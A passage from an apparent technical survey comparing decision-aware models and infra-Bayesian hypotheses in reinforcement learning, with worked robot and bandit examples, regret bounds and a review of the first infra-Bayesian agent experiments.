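They also prove that an agent in this setting is suboptimal if it stops learning. This result depends on the agent's goal, which is to maximize interactivity. Interactivity is the length of the shortest program that produces the agent's future behavior minus the length of the shortest program that does so when given its past behavior. An agent that repeats one action scores about zero because its future is simple. One that acts on coin flips also scores about zero because its past doesn't help to predict its future. Since the length of the shortest program is uncomputable, the practical version compares the prediction errors of a frozen predictor with those of one that keeps learning. If the second predictor also stops learning, the errors are identical and the score is zero by definition.

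So the theorem doesn't establish that a reward-seeking agent has to keep learning. The robot with a battery can learn the recharging policy and then stop learning without losing any reward. An agent in the district with changing customers would lose reward if it stopped, so whether stopping hurts depends on the world. The result about capacity is more general because it doesn't depend on the agent's goal.

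### Putting the agent into its own model

Proponents of decision-aware models could reply that such a model includes whatever affects reward, so it should include the agent's running time or memory if they affect reward, and can leave out the rest of the agent. *Artificial Agency Program* (2026) proposes something similar for the agent's objective, which would contain explicit budgets for observation, action, computation and memory. The agent could then weigh the resources that more thinking uses against the gain in prediction and control. The proposal is a research program and offers no guarantee, but the idea is easy to test on the robot.

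This approach works well when few facts are relevant. Suppose careful route planning raises the reward for a delivery on a full battery from 1 to 1.2, but uses so much power that the battery survives only 30% of these deliveries instead of 50%. The robot can treat "deliver after careful planning" as a third action. It should plan carefully, because this action combined with recharging is worth 7.36 from a full battery, compared with 6.90 for ordinary delivery. If careful planning earned only 1.1, it would be worth 6.75 and the robot should skip it. The model needs only the new action's reward and survival probability, not a description of how the planner works. The robot with the new route needs only a three-valued state that records whether the route is untried, good or bad.

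These successes depended on knowing which facts to add. One megabyte of memory has 2 to the power of 8 million possible contents, and the robot would have to find the few distinctions among them that affect reward. It would again judge relevance by its value estimates, so the same self-preserving errors can occur. Suppose the memory fills up after 10,000 trips and the robot then starts to overwrite its map. Before then, the amount of free memory has never affected reward, so the value estimate doesn't depend on it and the model isn't trained to predict what uses up memory.

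A model of the agent's computation must also cover the computation that the model itself adds. The total stays finite as long as predicting a computation takes less computation than doing it. For example, if predicting a computation adds 10% to it and predicting that addition adds another 1%, and so on, then the total is about 1.11 times the original. The robot can allow for that in advance.

Predicting what the agent will learn can come close to that. To know exactly what its model will look like after the next round of training, the robot would generally have to do the training. It can instead use a rule of thumb, such as that its errors halve whenever its records quadruple. Whether the rule holds depends on the robot's own learning algorithm, and such rules can fail abruptly. Lewandowski and colleagues tested agents that observed only their own actions, so each agent controlled everything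 it saw. An agent's score still depended on the parameters and learning rule of its value function, which it didn't observe. Policies made of deep linear networks sustained their interactivity, and larger networks, especially deeper ones, reached higher levels. Policies made of standard nonlinear networks collapsed. The outside world didn't cause the collapse, and a model of only the agent's observations and actions would have had no variable for what did.

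## Infra-Bayesian hypotheses: describing only part of the world

When an agent can't predict something, such as the collapse of its own policy network, an ordinary model must either leave it out, which amounts to assuming that it makes no difference, or assign it probabilities that may be badly wrong. In infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and decision that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed since 2020, a hypothesis can specify some features of the world and leave the rest open.

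Non-realizability motivates infra-Bayesian hypotheses. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) starts from the problem Demski and Garrabrant described, that the world is too large for an embedded agent to model exactly. An agent outside its world would have the same problem if the world contained other agents as complex as itself. Either agent may still know something true about the world.

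Suppose an agent sees a sequence of bits. At each step it can guess the next bit, earning 1 if right and 0 if wrong, or pass and earn 0.5. Every even-numbered bit is 0. The odd-numbered bits come from a process too complex for the agent to model. A Bayesian agent still has to assign probabilities to the odd-numbered bits, and if those bits depend on its guesses, it may guess them all wrong and earn only 0.5 per step on average.

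The infra-Bayesian hypothesis is the set of all probability distributions in which every even-numbered bit is 0. Some of these distributions make the odd-numbered bits fair coin tosses, others make them the digits of π, and others make them the opposite of whatever the agent would guess. The agent doesn't assign probabilities to the distributions, so its uncertainty about the odd-numbered bits is Knightian. It can guess 0 on even steps, pass on odd ones, and earn 0.75 per step under every distribution in the set.

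### Credal sets and the worst case

A credal set is a closed convex set of probability distributions. Closed means that the set contains the limit of any sequence of its members, and convex means that it contains every mixture of its members. The idea is older than infra-Bayesianism and comes from the study of imprecise probability. The lower expectation of a reward f over a credal set Ψ is the smallest expected value that any member gives it:

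E_Ψ[f] = min over μ in Ψ of E_μ[f]

Including all the mixtures does not lower the worst-case expected value, because a mixture's expected value always lies between those of its parts.

An infra-Bayesian agent follows the maximin rule, which picks the policy with the largest lower expectation. The delivery robot's credal set might contain every survival probability between 0.4 and 0.6 for a delivery on a full battery. This set includes the true probability of 0.5, a mixture of 0.4 and 0.6 that was missing from the robot's original class of two models. The probability may also change between deliveries, for example with the weather. A full battery is worth more than a low one, so the worst case is a survival probability of 0.4 at every delivery. The recharging policy has the largest lower expectation for each of the sets below.

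| Survival probability at each delivery | Guaranteed value from a full battery |
|---|---|
| Exactly 0.5 | 6.90 |
| Anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6 | 6.49 |
| Anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7 | 6.13 |
| Anywhere from 0 to 1 | 5.26 |

Larger sets cover more worlds but guarantee less. The hypothesis in the last row covers the battery that always lasts exactly two deliveries, which no model with only the states "full" and "low" could describe correctly. With this hypothesis, the robot can keep those two states, and it actually earns 7.01 after a recharge, compared with the guaranteed 5.26.

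### Regret against a hypothesis

The robot above knew which set to use, but a learning agent has a class of hypotheses and must find out which are true. Appel and Kosoy describe learning as a sequence of T rounds. In each round the agent chooses an action a, receives an observation o, and calculates a reward r(a, o) between 0 and 1. A model M assigns to each action a credal set M(a) of distributions over observations. M is true if the environment is consistent with it, meaning that after every possible history and for every action, the actual distribution of the next observation belongs to M(a). This distribution can change from round to round and depend on everything the agent has done so far. An environment can have several true models.

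The lower expectation of the reward for action a under M is f(a), the minimum expected reward over the distributions in M(a). The largest of these values over all actions, max f, is the maximin value of M. An agent that knows M can repeat the action with the largest f. The actual distribution is always in M(a), so the agent's expected reward is at least max f in every round and at least T × max f over T rounds.

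An agent that has to learn falls short of this by its regret. For a learning algorithm π,

Regret(π, M, T) = max over environments consistent with M of ( T × max f − expected total reward of π )

Suppose the regret against M is at most R. Regret is defined as the maximum over all environments consistent with M, so if M is true, the bound holds for the actual environment. The agent's expected total reward is then at least T × max f − R. If the maximin value is 0.75 and the regret after 10,000 rounds is at most 100, the expected total reward is at least 7,400. When several models are true, the guarantee holds for each of them, so the agent gets the strongest one.

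An agent can learn without ever having a full model. Suppose it has ten buttons, and hypothesis k is that button k always gives a reward of at least 0.9, with no constraint on the other nine. The agent presses the first button until it gives less than 0.9, then moves to the next and never returns. Measured against a reward of 0.9 per round, each round either adds no regret or adds at most 0.9 and eliminates a false hypothesis. If one of the ten hypotheses is true, the agent eliminates at most nine buttons, so its regret never exceeds 8.1. This bound holds even if a button whose hypothesis is false gives a reward of 1 for a thousand rounds and then nothing forever.

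A class is learnable if some algorithm's regret against every hypothesis in it grows no faster than T^p for some p below 1, so the regret per round shrinks to zero. The class with ten buttons is learnable, but a class with infinitely many buttons is not, because however many rounds the agent plays, there is some button it is very unlikely to have tried.

An agent can also give its hypotheses prior weights and pick the policy with the best weighted average of lower expectations, hence the "Bayesian" in the name. If a countable class is learnable and every hypothesis has positive weight, agents that choose this way learn every hypothesis in the class as they become more patient.

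### Updating without abandoning the plan

Such an agent needs a rule for updating its beliefs. If it conditions each member of its credal set separately on the evidence, it can end up abandoning a plan that it had good reason to make.

Suppose the robot's credal set consists of two distributions, A and B, and their mixtures. During the day a warning light may come on. If it does, the robot can keep delivering or return to the depot. If it stays dark, the robot has no choice to make. The rewards below are expected values for the rest of the day.

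| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the light comes on | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Reward if it stays dark | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Reward if it comes on and the robot keeps delivering | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Reward if it comes on and the robot returns | 0.4 | 0.5 |

In the morning, a plan to keep delivering is worth 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55 under A and 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.73 under B, so it guarantees 0.55. A plan to return is worth 0.30 under A and 0.77 under B, so it guarantees 0.30. The robot therefore plans to keep delivering.

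When the light comes on, if the robot conditions A and B on it separately, delivering is worth 0.9 or 0.1 and returning is worth 0.4 or 0.5. The worst cases are 0.1 and 0.4, so the robot returns. In the morning, a robot that updates this way can guarantee only 0.30, because it will not carry out the better plan. Separate conditioning also leaves out that the light was five times as likely under A as under B.

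Kosoy and Appel's rule replaces each distribution with a pair (m, b). Here m is a measure, which is like a probability distribution except that its total need not be 1, and b is a number called the offset. An agent starts with ordinary distributions and offsets of zero. When it observes an event E, each pair changes as follows:

(m, b) → ( m restricted to E, b + Σ m(x) × r(x) )

The sum runs over the outcomes x outside E, and r(x) is the reward the agent's plan would have earned in outcome x. The value of a policy is then the minimum of Σ m(x) × r(x) + b over all pairs, where this sum runs over the outcomes inside E.

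After the light comes on, A keeps a total measure of 0.5 and has an offset of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. B keeps 0.1 and has an offset of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Delivering is worth 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.10 = 0.55 under A and 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.72 = 0.73 under B. Returning is worth 0.30 under A and 0.77 under B. These values are the same as those calculated in the morning, so the robot keeps to its plan.

The rule usually ends with a rescaling, which doesn't affect the choice. The agent calculates the value of the set if every outcome after the observation earned 0, which is 0.10 here, and its value if every outcome earned 1, which is 0.60. It subtracts 0.10 from the offsets and then divides everything by the difference, 0.50. Delivering is then worth 0.9 and returning 0.4. For a single probability distribution, the difference equals the probability of the observation, and the rule reduces to Bayes' rule. An agent with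 several hypotheses multiplies the weight of each by its own difference, as a Bayesian multiplies by likelihoods. A hypothesis drops out if nothing the agent does can still matter under it, because its difference is zero.

Unlike a Bayesian posterior, the updated beliefs depend on the reward. Suppose the reward under B when the light stays dark is 0.1 instead of 0.8, while the probabilities and the rewards after the light comes on stay the same. B's offset falls from 0.72 to 0.09. Delivering is then worth 0.55 under A and 0.10 under B, while returning is worth 0.30 and 0.14, so the robot should return because returning has the better worst case. The offset matters because it affects which distribution is the worst case. If there were only one distribution, the offset would add the same constant to every option and couldn't change the choice. An agent whose reward changes must therefore recompute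 its offsets, which requires knowing what would have happened in branches it never saw.

The robot has a reason to care about the 0.8 it would have earned if the light had stayed dark. Regret bounds compare whole policies from the start, so a learning algorithm that aims at them should carry out the policy that looked best at the start. A robot that judges only the branch it is in has a reason to ignore the 0.8, but by doing so it gives up the morning's guarantee of 0.55. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published an equivalent rule in 1993. The main novelty of infra-Bayesianism is combining imprecise probability with reinforcement learning. Sets of such pairs that meet some further conditions are called infradistributions. The entry *infra-Bayesianism* in nLab, an online mathematics wiki, describes them as a generalization of credal sets, which generalize probability distributions.

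### What remains of realizability

The guarantee for each hypothesis applies only if the true world belongs to it, so the theory still needs a true hypothesis in the class. The designer can always meet this requirement by including the hypothesis that allows everything, but that hypothesis guarantees only what the agent could get without knowing anything about the world. The usefulness of the guarantees therefore depends on how informative the true hypotheses in the class are. The table ranks four hypotheses about the sequence of bits.

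| Hypothesis | Policy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Any sequence is possible | Always pass | 0.5 |
| Every even-numbered bit is 0 | Guess 0 on even steps, pass on odd ones | 0.75 |
| The same, and at least 70 of every 100 odd-numbered bits are 1 | Guess 0 on even steps, 1 on odd ones | 0.85 |
| One exact sequence | Guess every bit | 1 |

All four hypotheses can be true of the same world. An agent too small to hold the exact sequence can still have the first three in its class, and if it has low regret against all of them, it earns nearly 0.85 per step. If the hypothesis about the odd-numbered bits is false, the agent is still guaranteed nearly 0.75. A Bayesian agent's strongest guarantees require the true world to be in its class, whereas here the guarantee weakens gradually.

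A world can match a hypothesis statistically and still not belong to it. Suppose the third hypothesis were instead that each odd-numbered bit is 1 with probability at least 0.7, whatever came before. If a deterministic program produces the bits, the next bit is 1 with probability either 0 or 1 given the history, so the world would not belong to this set even if 80% of the odd-numbered bits were 1. The version in the table avoids this by constraining the number of ones in a block. An agent in a deterministic world has to phrase its statistical knowledge this way or accept that its hypotheses are only approximately true. Accepting approximate hypotheses may do little harm in practice, because no quick computation can distinguish good pseudorandom bits from random ones.

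### The regret bounds of 2025

An agent gets these guarantees only if one algorithm has low regret against every hypothesis in the class. Appel and Kosoy work out when such an algorithm exists. One of their intended applications is a household robot whose own movements follow fairly stable probabilities. The behavior of the people around it does not, and it may depend on the robot's earlier actions in ways that are hard to predict, so it needs to be described by a set of distributions.

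They extend the decision-estimation coefficient, which Dylan Foster and colleagues defined for ordinary models. A good learner should choose actions that either earn nearly as much as possible or reveal which hypotheses are false, and the coefficient, written dec(ε), measures how well an agent can do this. It is roughly the largest regret the agent must risk against hypotheses that its actions can't distinguish from its current estimate. The parameter ε sets how much a hypothesis can differ from that estimate and still count as indistinguishable.

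For credal sets, the distance between an estimate and a hypothesis has to be asymmetric. If the estimate is that the battery survives with probability exactly 0.5, its distance to the hypothesis "between 0.4 and 0.6" is zero, because that hypothesis allows 0.5. The distance in the other direction is about 0.07. (Appel and Kosoy use the Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no outcome in common.)

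Their algorithm, Estimations to Decisions, repeats four steps:

1. An estimator predicts the distribution of observations for each action.
2. The agent computes the probabilities for its actions that minimize the coefficient for this estimate, and draws an action.
3. It receives an observation.
4. It drops every hypothesis whose total distance from the estimates so far exceeds a threshold β.

For every hypothesis in the class, the regret is at most

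2T × dec(ε) + α + 2Tδ, with ε = √(β/T)

Here δ is the allowed probability that the estimator fails, and α limits how much the estimator overpredicts rewards in total. Accurate estimates can't stay too optimistic for long with ordinary models, but they can with credal sets. Suppose a true hypothesis is that an action's reward is at least 0.7, the actual reward is 0.8, and the estimator keeps predicting 0.9. The hypothesis allows 0.9, so the estimate counts as perfectly accurate, but the agent keeps expecting 0.1 too much.

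Appel and Kosoy's estimator works like a prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor who bets against the market's predictions whenever they conflict with the hypothesis. Another bettor profits whenever the market overpredicts rewards. The algorithm sets the predictions so that the bettors' total wealth stays constant whatever happens. No bettor can end up with more than that total, so the predictions can't keep conflicting with a true hypothesis or keep overpredicting rewards. For a finite class, β is ln(2 × number of hypotheses / δ), close to the figure for Bayesian updating with ordinary models, and α is at most √T × (1.67 + √(2 ln(1/δ))).

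With 1,000 hypotheses, a million rounds, δ of one in a million, and a class where dec(ε) = ε, β is 21.4, ε is 0.0046, and the regret is at most about 16,200, or 0.016 per round. After 100 million rounds, with δ of one in 100 million, the bound is 0.0018 per round. Multiplying the number of hypotheses by a thousand adds only 6.9 to β, so a large class is not hard to estimate. It can still be hard to explore, as with the infinite row of buttons, and dec(ε) measures that difficulty.

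The coefficient also separates learnable classes from unlearnable ones. If dec(ε) shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε and a good enough estimator exists, the class is learnable. If it shrinks more slowly than every power, no algorithm can learn the class. The bounds don't determine the exact rate of learning. For example, when dec(ε) shrinks like √ε, the upper bound on regret grows as T^(3/4) and the lower bound as T^(1/2).

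Robust linear bandits are one of two kinds of problem to which Appel and Kosoy apply the theory. Each hypothesis is a point in a Z-dimensional space. The point and the action determine a set of linear equations, and the hypothesis allows any distribution that satisfies them. Their regret bound grows with √T and in proportion to Z, whereas an earlier bound by Kosoy grew with Z². The new bound doesn't depend on the number of actions or observations, but it includes factors that describe the geometry of the problem and can be large.

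The other application is the robust Markov decision process, in which each state and action leads to a credal set over the reward and the next state. The agent acts in T episodes of H steps each, with S states and A actions. Appel and Kosoy treat a whole episode as one round, so the agent's "action" is a policy and its "observation" is everything that happens in the episode. They assume that in each hypothesis some allowed behavior of the environment keeps the expected reward for the rest of an episode at 1 or less. Up to logarithmic factors, the regret is then at most of order

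H × √(S³ × A × T)

The best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3), so the new one is better for large enough T. With 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound falls below the trivial bound of T only after 400,000 episodes. It falls below the earlier bound, adjusted for the different scale of rewards, only after about 40 million.

These results compare the agent with the maximin value rather than the best policy in hindsight. An earlier theorem shows that for some robust decision processes, regret against the best policy in hindsight must grow exponentially with episode length. The maximin value is a weaker benchmark, so this lower bound doesn't apply to it.

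The proof for robust decision processes replaces each hypothesis with a much simpler one. For each step and state, the simpler hypothesis has one recommended action and one inequality, which requires the expected reward plus some function of the next state to be at least a constant c after that action. It allows anything to happen after any other action. If the function gives the guaranteed value of the next state and c is the guaranteed value of the current one, every distribution that the original hypothesis allows also satisfies the inequality, so the simpler hypothesis is true whenever the original is. It also has the same maximin value. For the robot with a survival probability between 0.4 and 0.6, the simpler hypothesis for a full battery is just "deliver, and the reward plus 0.9 times the next state's value will average at least 6.49". Like a value-equivalent model, this hypothesis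 keeps only what affects value, but it sets a lower limit instead of requiring equality.

### Pessimism, computation and the choice of hypotheses

The agent assumes the worst only within each hypothesis, and it weighs the hypotheses against one another. This addresses the common objection that an agent that plans for the worst will be absurdly cautious. For example, a hypothesis that a meteor may destroy everything, whatever the robot does, gives every policy the same value and so has no influence on the choice.

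Hypotheses under which caution helps are harder to dismiss. Suppose the robot can work in the streets or stay in the depot, where it earns 0.3 a day. Under hypothesis N, working earns 0.9 every day. Hypothesis K puts no constraint on what happens in the streets, so the lower expectation of working is 0. Over 1,000 days, staying in the depot earns 300. The robot could instead work until a day earns less than 0.9 and then stay in the depot. This earns 900 if N is true and at least 299.7 under K. Even with a weight of 0.99 on K, the weighted average is 305.7, which is more than 300, so the robot goes out to work.

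The answer changes if a bad day can destroy the robot. Under K, going out may then earn nothing, and the robot stays in the depot forever if K's weight is above two thirds. No algorithm can have low regret against both hypotheses in that case. Bayesian agents with ordinary hypotheses also have trouble with irreversible mistakes, but judging each hypothesis by its worst member makes an infra-Bayesian agent more likely to refuse the risk.

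Pessimism can also sacrifice reward within a single hypothesis. If one route yields a reward between 0.50 and 0.52 and another between 0.49 and 0.99, the maximin rule picks the first. Proponents reply that the class should contain sharper hypotheses, such as "the second route yields at least 0.9". An algorithm with low regret against that hypothesis has to try the second route. The agent then earns nearly 0.9 if the hypothesis is true, and returns to the first route after a small loss if it is false. This reply is convincing when the class contains such hypotheses and testing them loses little reward.

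The theory uses the worst case, rather than the best case or something in between, because the worst case gives a guarantee. Whichever member of the set is true, the agent can expect at least the worst-case reward. An agent that judged the sequence of bits by the best case would guess on the odd-numbered steps and expect to be right every time, but it might always be wrong.

The amount of computation required is a more serious objection, particularly for an embedded agent. A hypothesis that leaves most of the world unspecified can be short. "Every even-numbered bit is 0" takes one line, while a full probability distribution over sequences of 100 bits can take about 10³⁰ numbers. Appel and Kosoy expect that in rich environments such hypotheses may be much easier to specify and learn than full models. But finding the worst case can be hard even when the hypothesis is short. If the reward depends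 on all the odd-numbered bits in some complicated way, the agent may have to search 2⁵⁰ (about a quadrillion) sequences to find the worst one.

They state that their learning algorithm is also not computationally efficient. In their example of robust decision processes, the agent has to choose among whole policies, and with 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps there are about 10⁶⁰ deterministic ones. It is an open question whether any polynomial-time algorithm achieves regret that grows with √T in this setting. An efficient algorithm exists for a similar two-player game, but it assumes that the agent can see the opponent's moves, which here would mean seeing which distribution from the set was in effect. Aryal and colleagues (2026) kept the computation manageable in their small agent by having it consider only a short list of policies. So the agent no longer has to represent its whole world,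 but the theory still assumes that it has unlimited time to compute.

Someone also has to choose the hypotheses. One proposed method starts from an ideal class that is too large to use, such as all computable worlds weighted by simplicity, and replaces each world with a manageable set of worlds that contains it. The agent then relies on the world having some simple properties it can exploit, which is much more plausible than the whole world being simple. But the method doesn't determine which properties to keep, and each world belongs to many possible sets, which give very different guarantees.

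If a set is too narrow, its guarantee can fail. A robot that assumes a survival probability between 0.4 and 0.6 expects at least 6.49 from a full battery, but if the true probability is 0.35, it gets 6.31. For learning predictors from data whose distribution varies, *Credal Learning Theory* (2024) proposes inferring a credal set from several training sets instead of fixing it in advance, and derives error bounds with and without realizability. The robot could similarly estimate the range of survival probabilities from its records of past winters. If a colder winter than any on record takes the true probability outside that range, the guarantee no longer applies.

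## Decision-aware and infra-Bayesian models compared

Neither approach tries to hold a complete model of the world. Infra-Bayesian agents use a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions, while decision-aware agents use a model that aims to be accurate only where accuracy affects decisions. Both can fail in an unusually cold winter, the first if its credal set is too narrow and the second if its model has a single wrong survival probability.

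| | Decision-aware model | Infra-Bayesian hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| What it leaves out | Whatever doesn't affect the values of the chosen policies | Anything, including features that affect reward |
| What must be true of the world | Some model in the class has the right values | Some informative hypothesis in the class is true |
| What follows if it is | The best policy in the model is the best in the world | A good learner earns nearly what the hypothesis guarantees |
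| When the reward changes | The model may be wrong and need retraining | The hypothesis stays true, but the agent must recompute its guarantee |
| When the world responds to the policy | A fixed model may not exist | The hypothesis can leave the response open or describe it |
| Computation | Heavy training, then planning in a small model | A search for the worst case, and no efficient general learning algorithm |
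| What researchers have built | MuZero and many other agents | A small agent for problems without states |

The main difference is in the first row. A value-equivalent model omits what doesn't affect value and makes a point prediction of the rest. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can also omit things that do affect value, but the agent then has to plan for the worst effect they could have.

### A street that may be closed

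Suppose the robot can reach a district by a long route, which earns 0.5 a day, or by a market street, which earns 1 if it is open and nothing if stalls block it. Whether stalls block the street depends on the decisions of more people than the robot could model. The street was open on 700 of the last 1,000 days. Every evening the robot hears whether it was open, whichever route it took.

A decision-aware model can leave out the stalls and the people because it needs only the average reward of the market street. If closures are random, that average, 0.7, gives the right value for each route.

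An infra-Bayesian robot might have two hypotheses. Under hypothesis A, the long route earns 0.5 a day and anything can happen in the street, so the best guarantee is 0.5 a day. Hypothesis B adds that the street is open on at least 55 of every 100 days, so taking the street guarantees an average of 0.55 a day. A robot with both hypotheses can use the street until a block of 100 days contains 46 closures, which refutes B, and then keep to the long route.

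The table gives the expected reward over the next 1,000 days in three worlds. In the third, a rival knows the robot's rule and blocks the street on exactly the days the robot would take it. The decision-aware robots take the street whenever their estimate for it is at least 0.5. The example and its calculations are original.

| Robot | Open on a random 70% of days | Open on a random 20% of days | Closed whenever the robot would use it |
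|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed estimate of 0.7 | 700 | 200 | 0 |
| Estimate from all records | 700 | 300 | 150 |
| Estimate from the last ten days | 691 | 489 | 227 |
| Hypothesis A only | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Hypotheses A and B | 700 | 483 | 477 |

When closures are random, the decision-aware robot with a ten-day memory does about as well as the robot with both hypotheses. It needs no list of hypotheses, so it is arguably the better design for those worlds. Against the rival, the decision-aware robot gets less than half the reward of the long route. It hears that the street was open on every day it stayed away, so it keeps going back. A robot that counted only its own trips would stop going back, but it would never notice if the street reopened for good.

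The robot with both hypotheses earns at least 477 whatever happens in the street, because it can lose at most 46 days' worth of the long route's reward before it gives up on B. No decision-aware robot in the table has such a guarantee. The robot with only hypothesis A has a higher guaranteed minimum, but it forgoes 200 in the first world.

Gelb's *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* motivates infra-Bayesianism with a betting problem that has the same structure. There are two yes-or-no questions, and each answer is equally likely to be yes or no. Omega, a powerful predictor, chooses which question to ask, and the agent can either refuse to bet or bet, winning $1.10 if it is right and losing $1 if it is wrong. A Bayesian who assumes that his bets can't affect which answers are true expects to gain $0.05 per bet. But he is right about both questions only a quarter of the time,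 so three quarters of the time Omega can ask him one he gets wrong, and he loses 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 1.10 = $0.475 per bet on average. The infra-Bayesian's credal set includes every way Omega might choose, so she refuses and loses nothing. A decision-aware model that assigned −$0.475 to betting would also make the agent refuse, but an agent that starts with an estimate of $0.05 has to lose money to learn that the estimate is wrong.

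### How much of the world each has to get right

A decision-aware model has to satisfy an equation, while an infra-Bayesian hypothesis needs only an inequality, which holds in more worlds.

The equation can hold approximately, but the bound on the resulting loss depends on the largest error in any state. Appel and Kosoy criticize a similar way to relax realizability, which adds a term to the regret bound for the distance between the true world and the model class. They write that this typically requires a good approximation across the whole state space, whereas realistic approximations often break down outside particular regions. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a model's Bellman updates are off by 0.01 in most states but by 1 in a few. With γ = 0.99, the bound allows a loss of 200, although no policy can earn more than 100. If the model overrates those few states, a planner may head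 for them. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can allow anything to happen in those states, and the infra-Bayesian guarantee is unaffected if the robot can avoid them.

The machine with four buttons and two lamps shows how each approach depends on the reward. When the reward moved from lamp x to lamp y, the planner with the value-equivalent model earned nothing. A hypothesis that predicts x and makes no prediction about y is still true after the change. The reward it guarantees is 0 for every button, so the agent knows it has no basis for choosing. This is better than being confidently wrong, but the agent still has to learn about y.

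Both approaches also have weaknesses in learning. The optimality theorem of Grimm and colleagues applies to a model with the right values, regardless of how the agent obtained it. Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, constructs counterexamples showing that MuZero's training objective fails in stochastic environments and, in some deterministic ones, needs exponentially many samples even when the data cover the environment sufficiently. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* concludes that the general guarantees provable for infra-Bayesian agents at the time of writing were "pretty weak", though the theory might plausibly bring the problem closer to a solution. Appel and Kosoy's regret bounds are an advance, but for robust decision processes they become informative only after very many episodes.

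### The first infra-Bayesian agent

Aryal and colleagues describe their agent as the first proof-of-concept implementation of infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning. It handles decision problems that have finitely many outcomes and no states, so its actions never change the situation it faces next.

The agent stores its beliefs as a finite list of measures with offsets. A credal set usually contains infinitely many distributions, but only its corners can determine the worst case. The update rule maps straight lines to straight lines, so it never creates new corners, and the agent only has to update the ones it has. As a check, Aryal and colleagues gave the agent a single measure, so it had no alternatives to take a worst case over, and ran it on four problems with two arms (actions that each have their own probability of giving a reward of 1). Its choices and regret exactly matched those of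 an ordinary Bayesian agent.

The first real test of the infra-Bayesian agent was an adversarial bandit with two arms. The first arm gives a reward with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown and possibly hostile process sets both probabilities at each step. The infra-Bayesian agent takes the second arm because its lowest possible probability is 0.4, compared with 0.3 for the first. It loses at most 0.3 per step relative to the better arm, which happens when the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4. Aryal and colleagues compared it with Bayesian agents whose priors put all their weight on one combination of extreme values for the two probabilities. Such an agent may choose the first arm and lose up to 0.5 per step, which happens when the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.8.

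This comparison favors the infra-Bayesian agent, as Aryal and colleagues acknowledge. A Bayesian agent with a uniform prior over the allowed region would also take the second arm, because the arms' average probabilities under that prior are 0.5 and 0.6. A sensible prior would therefore have been enough here, and the experiment shows that a Bayesian agent's choice depends on a prior that the problem doesn't supply. The infra-Bayesian agent also doesn't learn, so it keeps taking the second arm even if the first gives more reward for a thousand steps. That is right if the process is adversarial, but otherwise the agent gives up reward unnecessarily.

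In Newcomb's problem, the agent chose the best policy at every predictor accuracy. Aryal and colleagues report that the same approach is optimal in Death in Damascus and in a coordination game, and some of these problems require the agent to randomize. This is an advantage over fixed models, which can't represent a game that rewards differing from a prediction. But a conventional planner that chose among policies would do as well if it were given the same full description of the problem.

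The trap bandit is the only one of the three tests in which the infra-Bayesian agent learns. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. All agents start out considering each arm equally likely to be the 0.7 arm. In a risky world, the 0.7 arm also has a small chance of a catastrophe with a loss of 1,000, while a safe world has no catastrophes. The Bayesian agents assign a prior probability to the world being risky, but the infra-Bayesian agent doesn't assign one and considers the worst case. The table shows results for agents that always take the arm that currently looks best.

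| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 609.6 | 960 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |

Thompson sampling barely helped the Bayesian agent with the wrong prior, whose median regret was 595.2.

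The regrets fit runs of 100 steps and a 1% chance of catastrophe per pull of the trapped arm. With those values, the trapped arm's expected reward is 0.7 − 10 = −9.3 and the other arm's is 0.3, so each pull of the trapped arm adds 9.6 to the expected regret. The infra-Bayesian agent therefore typically pulled the trapped arm once. A payout from an arm is evidence that it pays better than the other, and in the worst case the better-paying arm is the trapped one, so the agent switches arms. In a safe world, the same reasoning leads it to the worse arm, where it loses 0.4 per step for 99 steps, or 39.6. The Bayesian agent with the wrong prior keeps pulling the trapped arm until the first catastrophe, and 100 pulls include at least one catastrophe 63% of the time.

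On these figures, a Bayesian agent prefers the arm with the higher payoff only if it gives a risky world a probability below 4%, because at 4% the expected loss of 10 per unit of risk cancels the gain of 0.4. When 99% of worlds are risky, a prior of 5% would be almost as wrong as 1%, but it would lead to the cautious choice. The result of 609.6 against 9.6 therefore fairly illustrates the harm a bad prior can do, but it depends on the prior being below 4%.

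The trap bandit also doesn't test non-realizability. Every agent's hypothesis class contained the true world, and the Bayesian agent's only fault was to give it too little weight. In the adversarial bandit, the infra-Bayesian agent's set contained the true world by design. Neither experiment shows what happens when all of an agent's hypotheses are false.

Aryal and colleagues state that their regret bounds remain linear, meaning the loss can grow in proportion to the number of steps. They measure regret against an agent that knows the true world. Appel and Kosoy measure it against the maximin value, and by that measure the agent in the adversarial bandit has no positive regret, because its expected reward is always at least 0.4 per step. Extending the agent to problems with several steps, continuous states, large classes of hypotheses and neural networks is left to future work.

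### Problems with a perfect predictor

Brittany Gelb's sequence *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* treats problems like Newcomb's more generally. In *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*, the agent faces the same problem repeatedly, and a predictor knows its policy exactly.

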